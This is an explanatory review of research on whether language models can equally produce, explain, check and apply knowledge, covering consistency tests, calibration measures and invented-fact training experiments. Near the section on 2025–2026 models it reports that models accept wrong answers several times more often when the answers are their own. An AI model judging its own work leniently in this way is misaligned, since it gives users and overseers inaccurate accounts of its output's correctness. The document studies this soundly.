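# Whether scale and reasoning training close the gaps between producing, explaining, checking and applying knowledge in language models

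## What the gaps are and how to tell whether one has closed

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and answers questions or carries out tasks by writing text. What it learns is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that nobody can read like an encyclopedia. Researchers therefore have to test what a model knows by giving it tasks, and the result often depends on the task.

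Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 on NBA basketball games from around 2013. When they asked for the final score, the model gave the right one about half the time. When they supplied a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. So for many games, the model can recognise a score it cannot recall.

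A model can also produce a correct answer and then reject it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8 and then answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

### Four uses of one piece of knowledge

A language model can produce an answer, explain the idea behind it, check a given answer, or apply the idea to a new case. For the leap year rule, listing the leap years between 1890 and 1910 is producing. Stating the rule, with its exception for most century years, is explaining. Spotting the mistake in a list that includes 1900 is checking, and counting the days between a date in February 1900 and one in March is applying. A person who knows the rule can usually do all four, so a school exam can test one and assume the rest,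 but a language model that can do one often fails at another.

A gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on two tasks that draw on the same knowledge, in percentage points. It has a direction. On the NBA games checking is ahead of producing; on 7+8 producing was ahead of checking. (When one model does both jobs, researchers call it the generator when it writes and the verifier, or validator, when it judges.)

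Models could plausibly be either better or worse at producing knowledge than at checking or understanding it. Davidson and colleagues point out that checking a fact requires only a choice between true and false, while producing it requires getting every piece of the answer right. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by contrast, hypothesizes that training teaches models directly to reproduce expert-like text, so their ability to produce it need not depend on understanding it.

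Seven pairs of tasks have enough published tests to track across successive models: writing an answer and judging it, recalling a fact and recognising it, defining a concept and using it, knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do, knowing two facts and combining them, solving problems and checking solutions, and stating the right action and carrying it out.

Davidson and colleagues divide the gaps between producing and checking into three kinds: factual, computational and aesthetic. A factual gap separates recall from recognition, as with the NBA scores. Answers are clearly right or wrong, and researchers can in principle trace the ability to particular training sentences. A computational gap separates solving a problem from checking a solution, as with a sudoku. Answers are just as clearly right or wrong, but the skill draws on many scattered training examples. An aesthetic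 gap separates recognising good work from producing it, as when someone can recognise a great sonnet but could never write one. There is no agreed way to score this kind of gap.

The division matters because the three kinds of gap should close differently. A factual gap should shrink as a model is exposed to a fact more often, and Davidson and colleagues found this in most of the open models they taught invented facts. A computational gap may come from the problem as much as from the model, since finding a solution can take far more work than checking one, at least with known methods. A strong model can still score 100% on both tasks if the test is easy enough for it, so the measured gap can be zero even though finding a solution still takes more work. It is hard to establish that an aesthetic gap has closed. The division does not cover explaining and applying, so it has no settled place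 for a model's failure to use a concept it can define.

### Four things that might close a gap

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a modern open model. The team first trained the model to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a batch of long documents. These stages produced a base model, which only predicts text. The team then trained it to imitate example answers, to favour the better of two answers, and finally to earn rewards through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters according to the score for each attempt at a task.

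Commercial training follows the same outline. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pretraining on 45 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and a last stage of distillation. Distillation usually means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, but DeepSeek used more than 40 specialised models as teachers.

Four features of this process are candidates for closing a gap, and each calls for a different comparison.

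| Possible cause | What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Number of parameters and amount of pretraining computation | Different sizes within one family |
| Instruction tuning | Further training on examples and human preferences, so that the model follows requests | A base model against its tuned version |
| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning that rewards checkable correct answers after a written chain of thought (the intermediate steps) | A matched pair: two models that share a base and differ mainly in this training |
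| Reasoning effort | How much chain of thought the model may write at answer time, with its parameters unchanged | One model at two effort settings |

None of these comparisons is as clean in practice as it looks in the table.

The best evidence on scale comes from base models, because later training can differ between sizes. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, only the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through the full later training. The smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion, learned their thinking and non-thinking modes by distillation from the flagships (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The developers chose distillation because it took a tenth of the computing time, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The finished 4-billion and 32-billion models therefore differ in training method as well as size. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and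 colleagues (2024) ran their main experiments on base models to keep later training from affecting the results, and found the instruction-tuned versions noisier.

A newer model can outperform an older one without being larger, so improvement between generations is not necessarily due to scale. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the base version of V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, beats the base version of the older V3.2, with 671 billion, on most tests. DeepSeek attributes this to better data, architecture and training.

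Comparing a base model with its tuned version may miss part of what instruction tuning does, because the base model may already have been trained on similar data. Olmo 3's developers, for example, added instruction data and written reasoning in the middle of its pretraining. The comparison can also overstate gains in knowledge. Song and colleagues warn that a model can score higher on a benchmark after fine-tuning simply because it now writes answers in the required format.

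Models with "instruct" in their names may now have had reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 8.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training to imitate examples, 23.3% after preference training and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. We would therefore learn little about the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing this model with its Think version.

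Good matched pairs for reasoning training are scarce. The best-known is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 using reinforcement learning for correct answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more closely matched pair, with one variant that answers directly and one that thinks first, both trained from the same base checkpoint on the same mix of data. At that stage, though, the difference comes from imitating written reasoning, and reinforcement learning follows. Olmo 3's Instruct and Think versions are not a matched pair, because Instruct starts from a partly trained Think model. In a trial with an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, starting there raised the average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because they apply it directly to the base model.

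Reasoning effort is the easiest cause to test because only a setting changes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) includes such a test on 160 puzzles about finding the most likely explanation for something. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the third of puzzles that people found hardest, its score rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, so an average over easy and hard items can hide most of the effect. On eight benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score rose from 67.1% at effort 25 to 76.3% at effort 100, the top of its 1-to-100 scale, while producing about two and a half times as much output.

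Running a model at low effort does not show what it would do without reasoning training, however, because the model has still had that training and has learned to keep its reasoning short. DeepSeek teaches the effort setting during reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty for long reasoning from the reward. The penalty shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises.

People most often compare an old product with a new one, which can show whether users still face a gap but not why it closed. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-5 in 2025. Between them the company changed the pretraining, the instruction tuning, the reasoning training and the amount of thinking at answer time, and it has not published the size of either model. If a gap that was wide in GPT-3.5 is gone in GPT-5, any of those four changes could be the cause. The test questions could also have entered the training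 data in the meantime. The cause can be unclear even when the models are much more alike. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini far better than GPT-4o at combining facts, but declined to name the cause because o4-mini is proprietary and both models can also use outside tools.

### Three measures that can disagree

Besides the gap itself, researchers use two other measures. The conditional failure rate is the share of items a model fails on the second task among those it passed on the first. Khandelwal and Pavlick's "compositionality gap", as they plot it, is a conditional failure rate rather than a difference between two accuracies. The consistency rate is how often a model's answers to two tasks agree, whether or not they are right.

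Suppose a test covers 100 concepts. An old model explains 50 of them and can use 35, including 30 that it explained. A new model explains 95 and can use 70, all of which it also explained.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Explains and uses | 30 | 70 |
| Explains but cannot use | 20 | 25 |
| Uses but cannot explain | 5 | 0 |
| Does neither | 45 | 5 |
| Gap, explaining ahead | 15 points | 25 points |
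| Conditional failure rate | 40% | 26% |
| Consistency rate | between 30% and 75% | between 70% and 75% |

The gap has grown by ten points while the conditional failure rate has fallen from 20 in 50 to 25 in 95. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The gap is the number of concepts a model can explain but not use minus the number it can use but not explain, so a model with 20 failures in each direction would have no gap. The conditional failure rate is the share of concepts the model explains well but cannot use, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust the model with the next step after a good explanation. By this measure the new model is better, although its good explanations are misleading for more concepts (25 against 20).

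The conditional rate also has a weakness, because it compares the two models on different items. The new model is scored on the 95 concepts it could explain, and the old model on only 50, which were probably the easier ones. Scoring both models on those same 50 would be fairer.

The counts alone do not determine the consistency rate, because two wrong answers may or may not rest on the same mistake. A verifier that always answers "correct" agrees with everything the generator writes, so in some tasks Li and colleagues sometimes asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, and in others they shuffled the order of two options. Guessing then gives a consistency rate of 50%. In their 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 reached 79.1% and the stronger GPT-4 reached 75.8%, so consistency does not necessarily rise with general ability.

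*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally treats a further difficulty, which arises when a question has many correct answers. A generator has to divide its probability among all the valid answers, while a verifier can accept every one. A low probability of generating a particular answer therefore doesn't show that the model rejects it.

### Ceilings, floors and guessing

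A gap can shrink because the model's accuracy is already close to the maximum. Song and colleagues measure how much a model's accuracy improves when it filters its own answers by its own judgement, and they note that a model already at 99% can gain at most one percentage point. They therefore also compute a relative gap, which is the gain divided by the largest gain possible. A model that goes from 60% to 80% gains 20 points and has a relative gap of 50%, while one that goes from 90% to 97% gains only 7 points but has a relative gap of 70%. With some methods of checking, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation, but the absolute gap did not.

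A model at the bottom of the scale that fails both tasks also has a gap of zero, but this gap has not yet opened, so it cannot have closed.

Guessing distorts comparisons when the two tasks have different formats. Random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right but almost never gets an NBA score right. The usual remedy is to divide the error rate by the error rate of pure guessing, which gives a chance-scaled rate of 1 for guessing and 0 for perfect performance. For questions with two possible answers, this means doubling the error rate. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) does this when models classify examples of a concept. Its overall rate of 0.55 on that task means that about 27 or 28 answers in 100 were wrong.

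On the NBA games, GPT-5.4 averaged 84% on checking and 50% on producing, a lead of 34 points for checking. Scaling doubles its checking error from 16% to 32%, while its producing error stays at 50%. Checking still leads, but by the equivalent of 18 points.

How plausible the wrong options are matters as much as how many there are. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the other options were far off the subject, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Two tests of checking are comparable only if their wrong options are about equally plausible.

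Scores can also fall below chance. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), one of Meta's Llama models recognised what a character in a story knew in 99.4% of cases, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about what the character would do or whether that behaviour was reasonable. These questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the chance-scaled rate is 1.45. Something makes the model favour the wrong option. If a successor scored 50%, the gap would narrow by more than 20 points, even though the successor might only be guessing.

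## Writing an answer and then judging it

### The Generative AI Paradox

People can usually understand more than they can produce. Someone who can't write a good short story can still follow one and answer questions about it. *The Generative AI Paradox*, the 2023 paper that gave this gap its best-known name, proposed that language models don't follow this pattern.

The hypothesis is that when a person and a model produce equally good answers to a task, the person will do clearly better on tests of understanding. A model could therefore show the paradox even if it judged answers better than it wrote them, as long as people who write equally well judge better still.

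The researchers tested understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, a model wrote an answer to a task, such as the next line of a dialogue, and separately tried to pick the right answer to the same task from a list. In interrogative evaluation, the model answered questions about its own output. For example, it wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to choose that summary from several. This test used only texts that human judges had accepted, so a bad article could not explain a wrong choice.

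The language experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and whether one statement supports another. Crowd workers rated the models' answers and human-written ones, and also took the multiple-choice tests. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote answers that were rated higher than the human-written ones but scored lower than people on the multiple-choice test. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets. When asked questions about text they had written, both models made frequent mistakes, and people reading the same text made fewer.

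GPT-4's accuracy at picking the correct summary fell from 100% to 19% when the errors in the wrong ones became subtle, while people stayed accurate. But GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and a human had written the correct one, so the test may partly have measured GPT-4's preference for its own style.

The interrogative test also has no measured human baseline, because the researchers assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Some of the errors they give as examples are debatable too. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house after years of "sketching designs", and then answered that one of them, Bob, had sketched the house once. The researchers marked this wrong, but in the story Bob makes only one sketch himself, and the group makes the earlier ones.

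The image results support the hypothesis only when the models are compared with people. On one set of demanding descriptions, the image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture for 62.6% of prompts. Separate models, built to match pictures to captions, did the judging, and the best of them picked the right picture out of two 84.5% of the time (guessing would score 50%). The models therefore scored higher at judging than at producing. The result still counts as support because people picked the right picture every time and, the researchers assumed, could not have made the pictures.

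One language experiment went against the pattern. When GPT-4 had to follow exact rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and last is "math", it was often better at telling whether its text obeyed the rule than at obeying it. The direction of the gap seems to depend heavily on how many answers count as right. Producing a reply in a dialogue is easy because almost any sensible one will do, but very few sentences satisfy the word-position rule.

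In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues found that four models were worse at evaluating answers to trivia questions than at answering the questions, even though such questions have few right answers. Some models also correctly marked answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and the researchers doubted whether these judgements were based on the relevant knowledge.

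### Does a model agree with itself?

Li and colleagues dropped the comparison with people and asked only whether a model's judgement matches its own answer. One of their items is the subtraction 89541 − 9374, and the test goes like this:

1. The model writes one correct and one incorrect answer. In the published example it gives 80167 and 98815.
2. The experimenters pick one of the two at random.
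3. In a new prompt, the model sees the question with that answer and has to reply "True" or "False".
4. The pair counts as consistent if the model accepts the answer it offered as correct, or rejects the one it offered as incorrect.

A wrong answer such as 80157 would also have counted as consistent if the model had given it as the correct answer and then judged it correct. For trivia, the second prompt has the model choose between two options. For example, when asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model gives Walter as the right answer and John as a misleading one. The second prompt then lists both names in random order.

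These were the consistency rates in June 2023, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Keeping to a persona against a conflicting task | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
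| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

Alpaca's average includes its score of 51.6% on a sixth task, giving harmless replies to harmful questions. The OpenAI models have no score on this task because they gave a stock reply to every question.

GPT-4's average consistency is below GPT-3.5's because of the persona task. Without it, GPT-4 leads by 81.8% to 79.0%. In that task, the model is instructed to write as, for example, an advocate of gun control, and is then asked for a text on the benefits of the Second Amendment. In the published example, the model praises the right to bear arms and then, as verifier, attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment. This counts as inconsistent, although the verifier is right and the generator failed to follow the instruction. Similarly, in the published equation example, the generator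 gives 4×7 + 3×11 to reach 52, and the verifier correctly rejects it because the sum is 61.

A low consistency rate can mean that a model rejects its own right answers, as with 7+8, or that it correctly rejects its wrong ones. Alpaca's low rate on the equations came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, since its verifier was right 97% of the time and its generator 44%. Its consistency on the equations rose from 50.2% to 71.2% when it wrote out its working, which is an early sign that thinking at answer time helps.

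Li and colleagues then tried to train the disagreement away. In consistency fine-tuning, a model answers and judges a large set of questions, and the experimenters keep only the pairs that agree. They train the model on both halves of those pairs, then repeat the process with the improved model. This needs no answer key, because agreement is itself a rough filter for correctness: on trivia, the consistent answers scored about 10% higher than the inconsistent ones. (Some self-improvement methods use a model's own verifier as a filter in a similar way.)

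Over three rounds of training on the filtered pairs, Alpaca-30B's average consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. With the unfiltered pairs, it was 63.4% after training. Training on the filtered pairs also improved consistency on writing styles and kinds of question that were not in the training data.

Accuracy improved much less evenly. Li and colleagues report average gains of 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the verifier. On the persona task, the generator's accuracy doubled, from 41.8% to 83.7%. On trivia, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. On the equations, consistency was 97% after the third round, but the generator's accuracy had fallen from 62.5% to 47.5%. A model can evidently become more consistent without becoming much more accurate, so a rising consistency rate is weak evidence that its knowledge has become more usable.

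### Answers the model would rarely give

Li's test covers only answers the model itself generated. Verifiers often have to judge text from elsewhere, so *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which the generator and the verifier should agree about every candidate answer, including unlikely ones.

They compute two numbers for each candidate answer. The first is the log-odds that the model would generate it, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. The second is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when a prompt asks whether the answer is right. They then correlate the two numbers across all questions and candidates, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

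Their examples come from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". It also answers no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of".

Across a whole set of such category questions, the model's correlation was 76.4. Much of that is because both numbers were higher for true statements than for false ones. Among the true statements alone, the correlation was 54.8, and for correct trivia answers it was 19.4.

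The training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-and-answer pairs at a time. If the generator favours one, the method trains the verifier to give that one a higher probability of "yes". The correlation rises by an average of 31.8 points on the 0-to-100 scale, although *RankAlign*'s abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%.

The correlation on categories reached 94.2 with little loss of accuracy. On trivia it rose from 19.4 to 56.8, but the trained Gemma model accepted only 39.8% of correct answers, down from 63.7%, and its generator became much worse at ranking correct answers highly. The two Llama models in the study lost little generator accuracy on trivia. All three models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about scale.

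The poodle example also shows a problem with the measure. People rarely call a poodle "a kind of mammal", because "dog" comes to mind first, so a model trained on human text will rarely do so either. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a July 2026 paper that shares three of its four authors with *RankAlign*, tries to correct for this.

Suppose someone asks a model for an example of a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both right, but oganesson is a very rare word. The correction uses a second prompt, which asks for a wrong answer. With invented numbers, a perfectly consistent model might look like this:

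| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | Verifier's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.4% | 100 | 99% |
| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 99% |
| Oxygen | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |

An uncorrected measure compares oganesson's 0.1% with the verifier's 99% and shows a large gap. It even ranks oxygen above oganesson. A rare word is rare under both prompts, so the ratio removes the effect of rarity and agrees with the verifier on all three answers.

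The paper derives the ratio from an idealised speaker who, when asked for a right answer, never gives one they think is wrong, and the reverse when asked for a wrong one. Write V for the probability that the speaker takes an answer to be right. Asked for a right answer, the speaker gives this one with probability V × a, where a is how readily they say it when they think it is right. Asked for a wrong answer, they give it with probability (1 − V) × b, where b is how readily they say it when they think it is wrong. Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

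V / (1 − V) = (probability when asked for a right answer / probability when asked for a wrong answer) × (b / a).

If we assume a word is equally rare in both situations, b/a is 1 and drops out. Nobody can measure b/a in a real model.

A cheaper version of the correction divides by the probability of the answer with no question in front of it. The researchers tried both versions without any training, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and, for code, on the 31-billion Gemma 4. These were the correlations between generator and verifier:

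| Task | Uncorrected | Divided by the wrong-answer probability | Divided by the no-question probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 16.3 | 25.3 | 44.0 |
| Writing Python code | 34.1 | 38.5 | 22.4 |
| Naming members of a category | 31.5 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

The models did not change, so part of the gap came from how it was measured. But the correction that took less compute made results worse on code, and no correlation rose above 50. A good deal of real disagreement probably remains.

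The researchers also built the correction into a training method, FLORA. It trains the generator to rank answers as the verifier does, the opposite direction to RankAlign, because the verifier does better than the generator on the chosen tasks. On code, Gemma 4's correlation reached 76.3, against 49.0 for the best earlier method, and the verifier did not get worse. But the tests used fixed sets of answers, some of them deliberately odd, such as correct programs with every variable name in capitals. They do not show that the model's own first answer has improved.

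### What a model's probabilities favour and what it answers

Another way to deal with rare words is to compare two texts that are almost identical. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other has an agreement error. One English pair is "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out".

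They tested each model in two ways. The direct test checks which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability. In the explicit test, the model sees both sentences and has to say which is grammatically correct. Guessing scores 50% on either test. They call the difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap, and a positive gap means the model scored higher on the direct test.

Google's Gemma 3 family gives the clearest view of scale, because Chen and Jumelet tested four sizes, each as a base model and after further training. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap fell steeply between the smallest and the largest:

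| Gemma 3 | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.3 points | 7.0 points |
| After instruction tuning and other later training | 22.8 points | 3.8 points |

In the languages with the least text, the trained models' gap stayed small, at 3.5 points for the smallest model and 4.7 for the largest. This is a floor effect, because the models gave the right sentence the higher probability only slightly more often than chance.

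Since base models show the gap too, instruction tuning cannot be its origin. Languages with a large gap in the base model also tend to have a large one after training. One might still think that instruction tuning closes the gap by teaching a model to answer questions, and the table seems to support this. The accuracies behind the gaps suggest otherwise, at least for large models. These are the averages over all 101 languages for the largest model in each family, in per cent:

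| Model | Base, by probability | Base, when asked | Tuned, by probability | Tuned, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |

Later training hardly changed how well these models answered the question (the average went from 70.1% to 69.6%), but the accuracy of their probabilities fell in every family. Gemma 3's gap halved mainly because its probability score, the higher of the two, dropped by almost 5 points. Gemma 4's probability score also dropped, which left its answers 6 points ahead. Part of the drop may come from the test, because Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain sentences and models with later training on sentences inside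 a chat format.

Instruction tuning does seem to help a small model put its knowledge into an answer. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model scored close to chance when asked, even in the best-resourced languages, and the paper's figures imply that later training raised its score to roughly 60%. At 27 billion parameters, the base model already answered about as well as the tuned one.

At similar sizes, the base models' gap fell from 9.0 points in Qwen 3 to 1.5 in Qwen 3.5, and from 11.0 in Gemma 3 to 1.2 in Gemma 4. Something besides size must have helped in the newer models' pretraining. A natural guess is more text in the form of questions and answers, but the developers have not published their training data. Chen and Jumelet switched off the thinking mode of every model that had one, so their results don't show whether reasoning affects the gap.

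### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either 2023 test, with its original tasks, on models from 2025 or 2026. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating Li's. Five models wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films. Each model later judged its own statements, without seeing the labels, as true, false or "I don't know". Excluding the "I don't know" answers, GPT-5's judgments matched its original labels 98.9% of the time, Grok 4's 97.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 94.3%, Claude Opus 4's 93.4% and those of DeepSeek's reasoning model 91.7%.

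These rates are not clearly better than the 95.3% GPT-4 reached on trivia in 2023, although the formats differ too much for a direct comparison. The ranking is misleading. Claude Opus 4 was the most accurate judge of all five models' combined statements, and it scored higher on those by GPT-5, Gemini and Grok than on its own. The other models also did badly on Claude's statements. Claude probably wrote subtler falsehoods, which lowered its consistency.

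Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. All scores are on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (full agreement). When models wrote a single valid example of a concept and then judged it, the average score was 0.89. In an earlier study by Mancoridis and colleagues, models often rejected their own examples. When models wrote an explanation that was meant to be fully correct and then judged it, the average was 0.66. In a yes-or-no test, 0.66 means agreeing about 83% of the time, so the gap remains in recent models.

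It is less clear whether more agreement would be good. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. This is only a correlation across ten models, but it is plausible because a model that always agrees with itself also agrees with its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this directly with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

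The evidence on reasoning is scattered. In *UQ* (2025), the ability to judge answers to hard questions improved faster from OpenAI's o3-mini to o3 than the ability to produce them, which widened the gap in favor of judging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found GPT-5 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at catching errors in its own mathematics, although both are reasoning models. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its gap on facts did not narrow. None of these studies compared matched models with and without reasoning training, so we don't know whether the training itself makes a model a better judge of what it has written.

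## Recognising a fact and recalling it

A question about a fact usually has a single right answer, so recalling and recognising are easier to compare than writing a story and judging one. But researchers can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. If a model recognises a basketball score but can't recall it, the score may have appeared too few times. To control for this, Davidson and colleagues invented facts and taught them to models.

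### Three phases in the life of an invented fact

They used 150 invented facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They had ten differently worded sentences stating each fact, and trained eight open models on these sentences alone. The models were one of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

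After every pass through the sentences, the researchers tested each model on three tasks it had not practised. It had to name the cure for the disease, accept the right cure when asked about it, and reject a wrong one. Models tend to agree with whatever answer a question contains, so the researchers asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the training had merely taught the model to link the drug with every disease.

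The recall score is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. The checking score depends on how often users propose wrong answers. If α is the share of proposed answers that are false, then

checking score = (1 − α) × (share of true claims accepted) + α × (share of false claims rejected)

A model that always gave the same verdict would score α or 1 − α, so the researchers subtract the larger of the two from a model's score to measure how much its checking adds. On the 2013 NBA games, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, which gives it a score of 84% if half of all claims are false. If only one claim in ten is false, it scores 81%, while accepting every claim would score 90%. A model can therefore be well ahead at checking and still not help users whose claims are nearly always true. For the gaps they report, the researchers set α to one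 half and subtract nothing for guessing.

In the learning phase, checking improved before recall in every model family and at both sizes. For a while, models checked facts with accuracy well above chance but almost never recalled them. The gap then closed as both scores approached their maximum, except in the smaller Phi-4 model, which kept a gap throughout. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts the training text, improved steadily during this time, so a developer watching only that measure would not have seen the gap open or close.

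The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while accuracy at checking them declined slowly and levelled off well above recall. So the gap between checking facts and recalling them can reopen if a model goes on learning other things.

In the updating phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the sentences for a fact with a new answer and continued training. When asked the question, the models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to check the answers, they accepted both, which a developer who tested only recall would miss. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because no training sentence says that the old answer has stopped being true, and real news often leaves this out too.

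The larger models learned faster and remained better at checking after the unrelated training. They still showed all three patterns, learning to check facts before they could recall them, losing recall more easily than checking, and accepting outdated answers. This is only a rough test of scale, because the two sizes often also differ in training data. The facts also appeared in short, clean sentences late in training, whereas models learn most real facts from messier text during pretraining.

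### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To test whether commercial models behave the same way, the team used press coverage as a stand-in for exposure. News outlets report the closing value of the S&P 500 index every trading day, NBA scores get less attention, and hardly anyone writes about old lottery draws. Recent events also have more coverage than older ones because the web has grown. For each year from 2002 to 2024, the researchers sampled 100 closing values, 50 games and 40 Mega Millions lottery draws. The false claims were close to the truth, such as an index value wrong by up to 2%.

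GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the newest models in the May 2026 study, showed the same stages as the small open models. They could neither recall nor check the least-covered facts, could check but not recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with more coverage still. They reached the last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers. This evidence would be weak by itself, because recent events differ from old ones in more than coverage, but it fits the controlled experiment well.

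The 2013 basketball figures show what the gap means for users. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a final score, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT-5.4 for the score, they have about a 50% chance of the right answer. If instead each asks the model to check their own version, there are four possible results:

| Verdict | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score accepted | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
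| Only Bob's score accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither accepted | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Checking settles the dispute correctly far more often than recall does, and rarely settles it in Bob's favour. The calculation assumes that the model's errors on the two claims are unrelated. If the model tends to say yes when it is unsure, it will accept both scores more often than the table shows.

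Checking a claim with a second company's model is less helpful than it may seem, because the two models can make the same mistakes. On share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false claim 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The team looked for the multi-verse state in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. Models rejected these claims less often than claims about a random song from the top ten. The odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the effect was strongest when the song had held the rank one week before or after the week in question.

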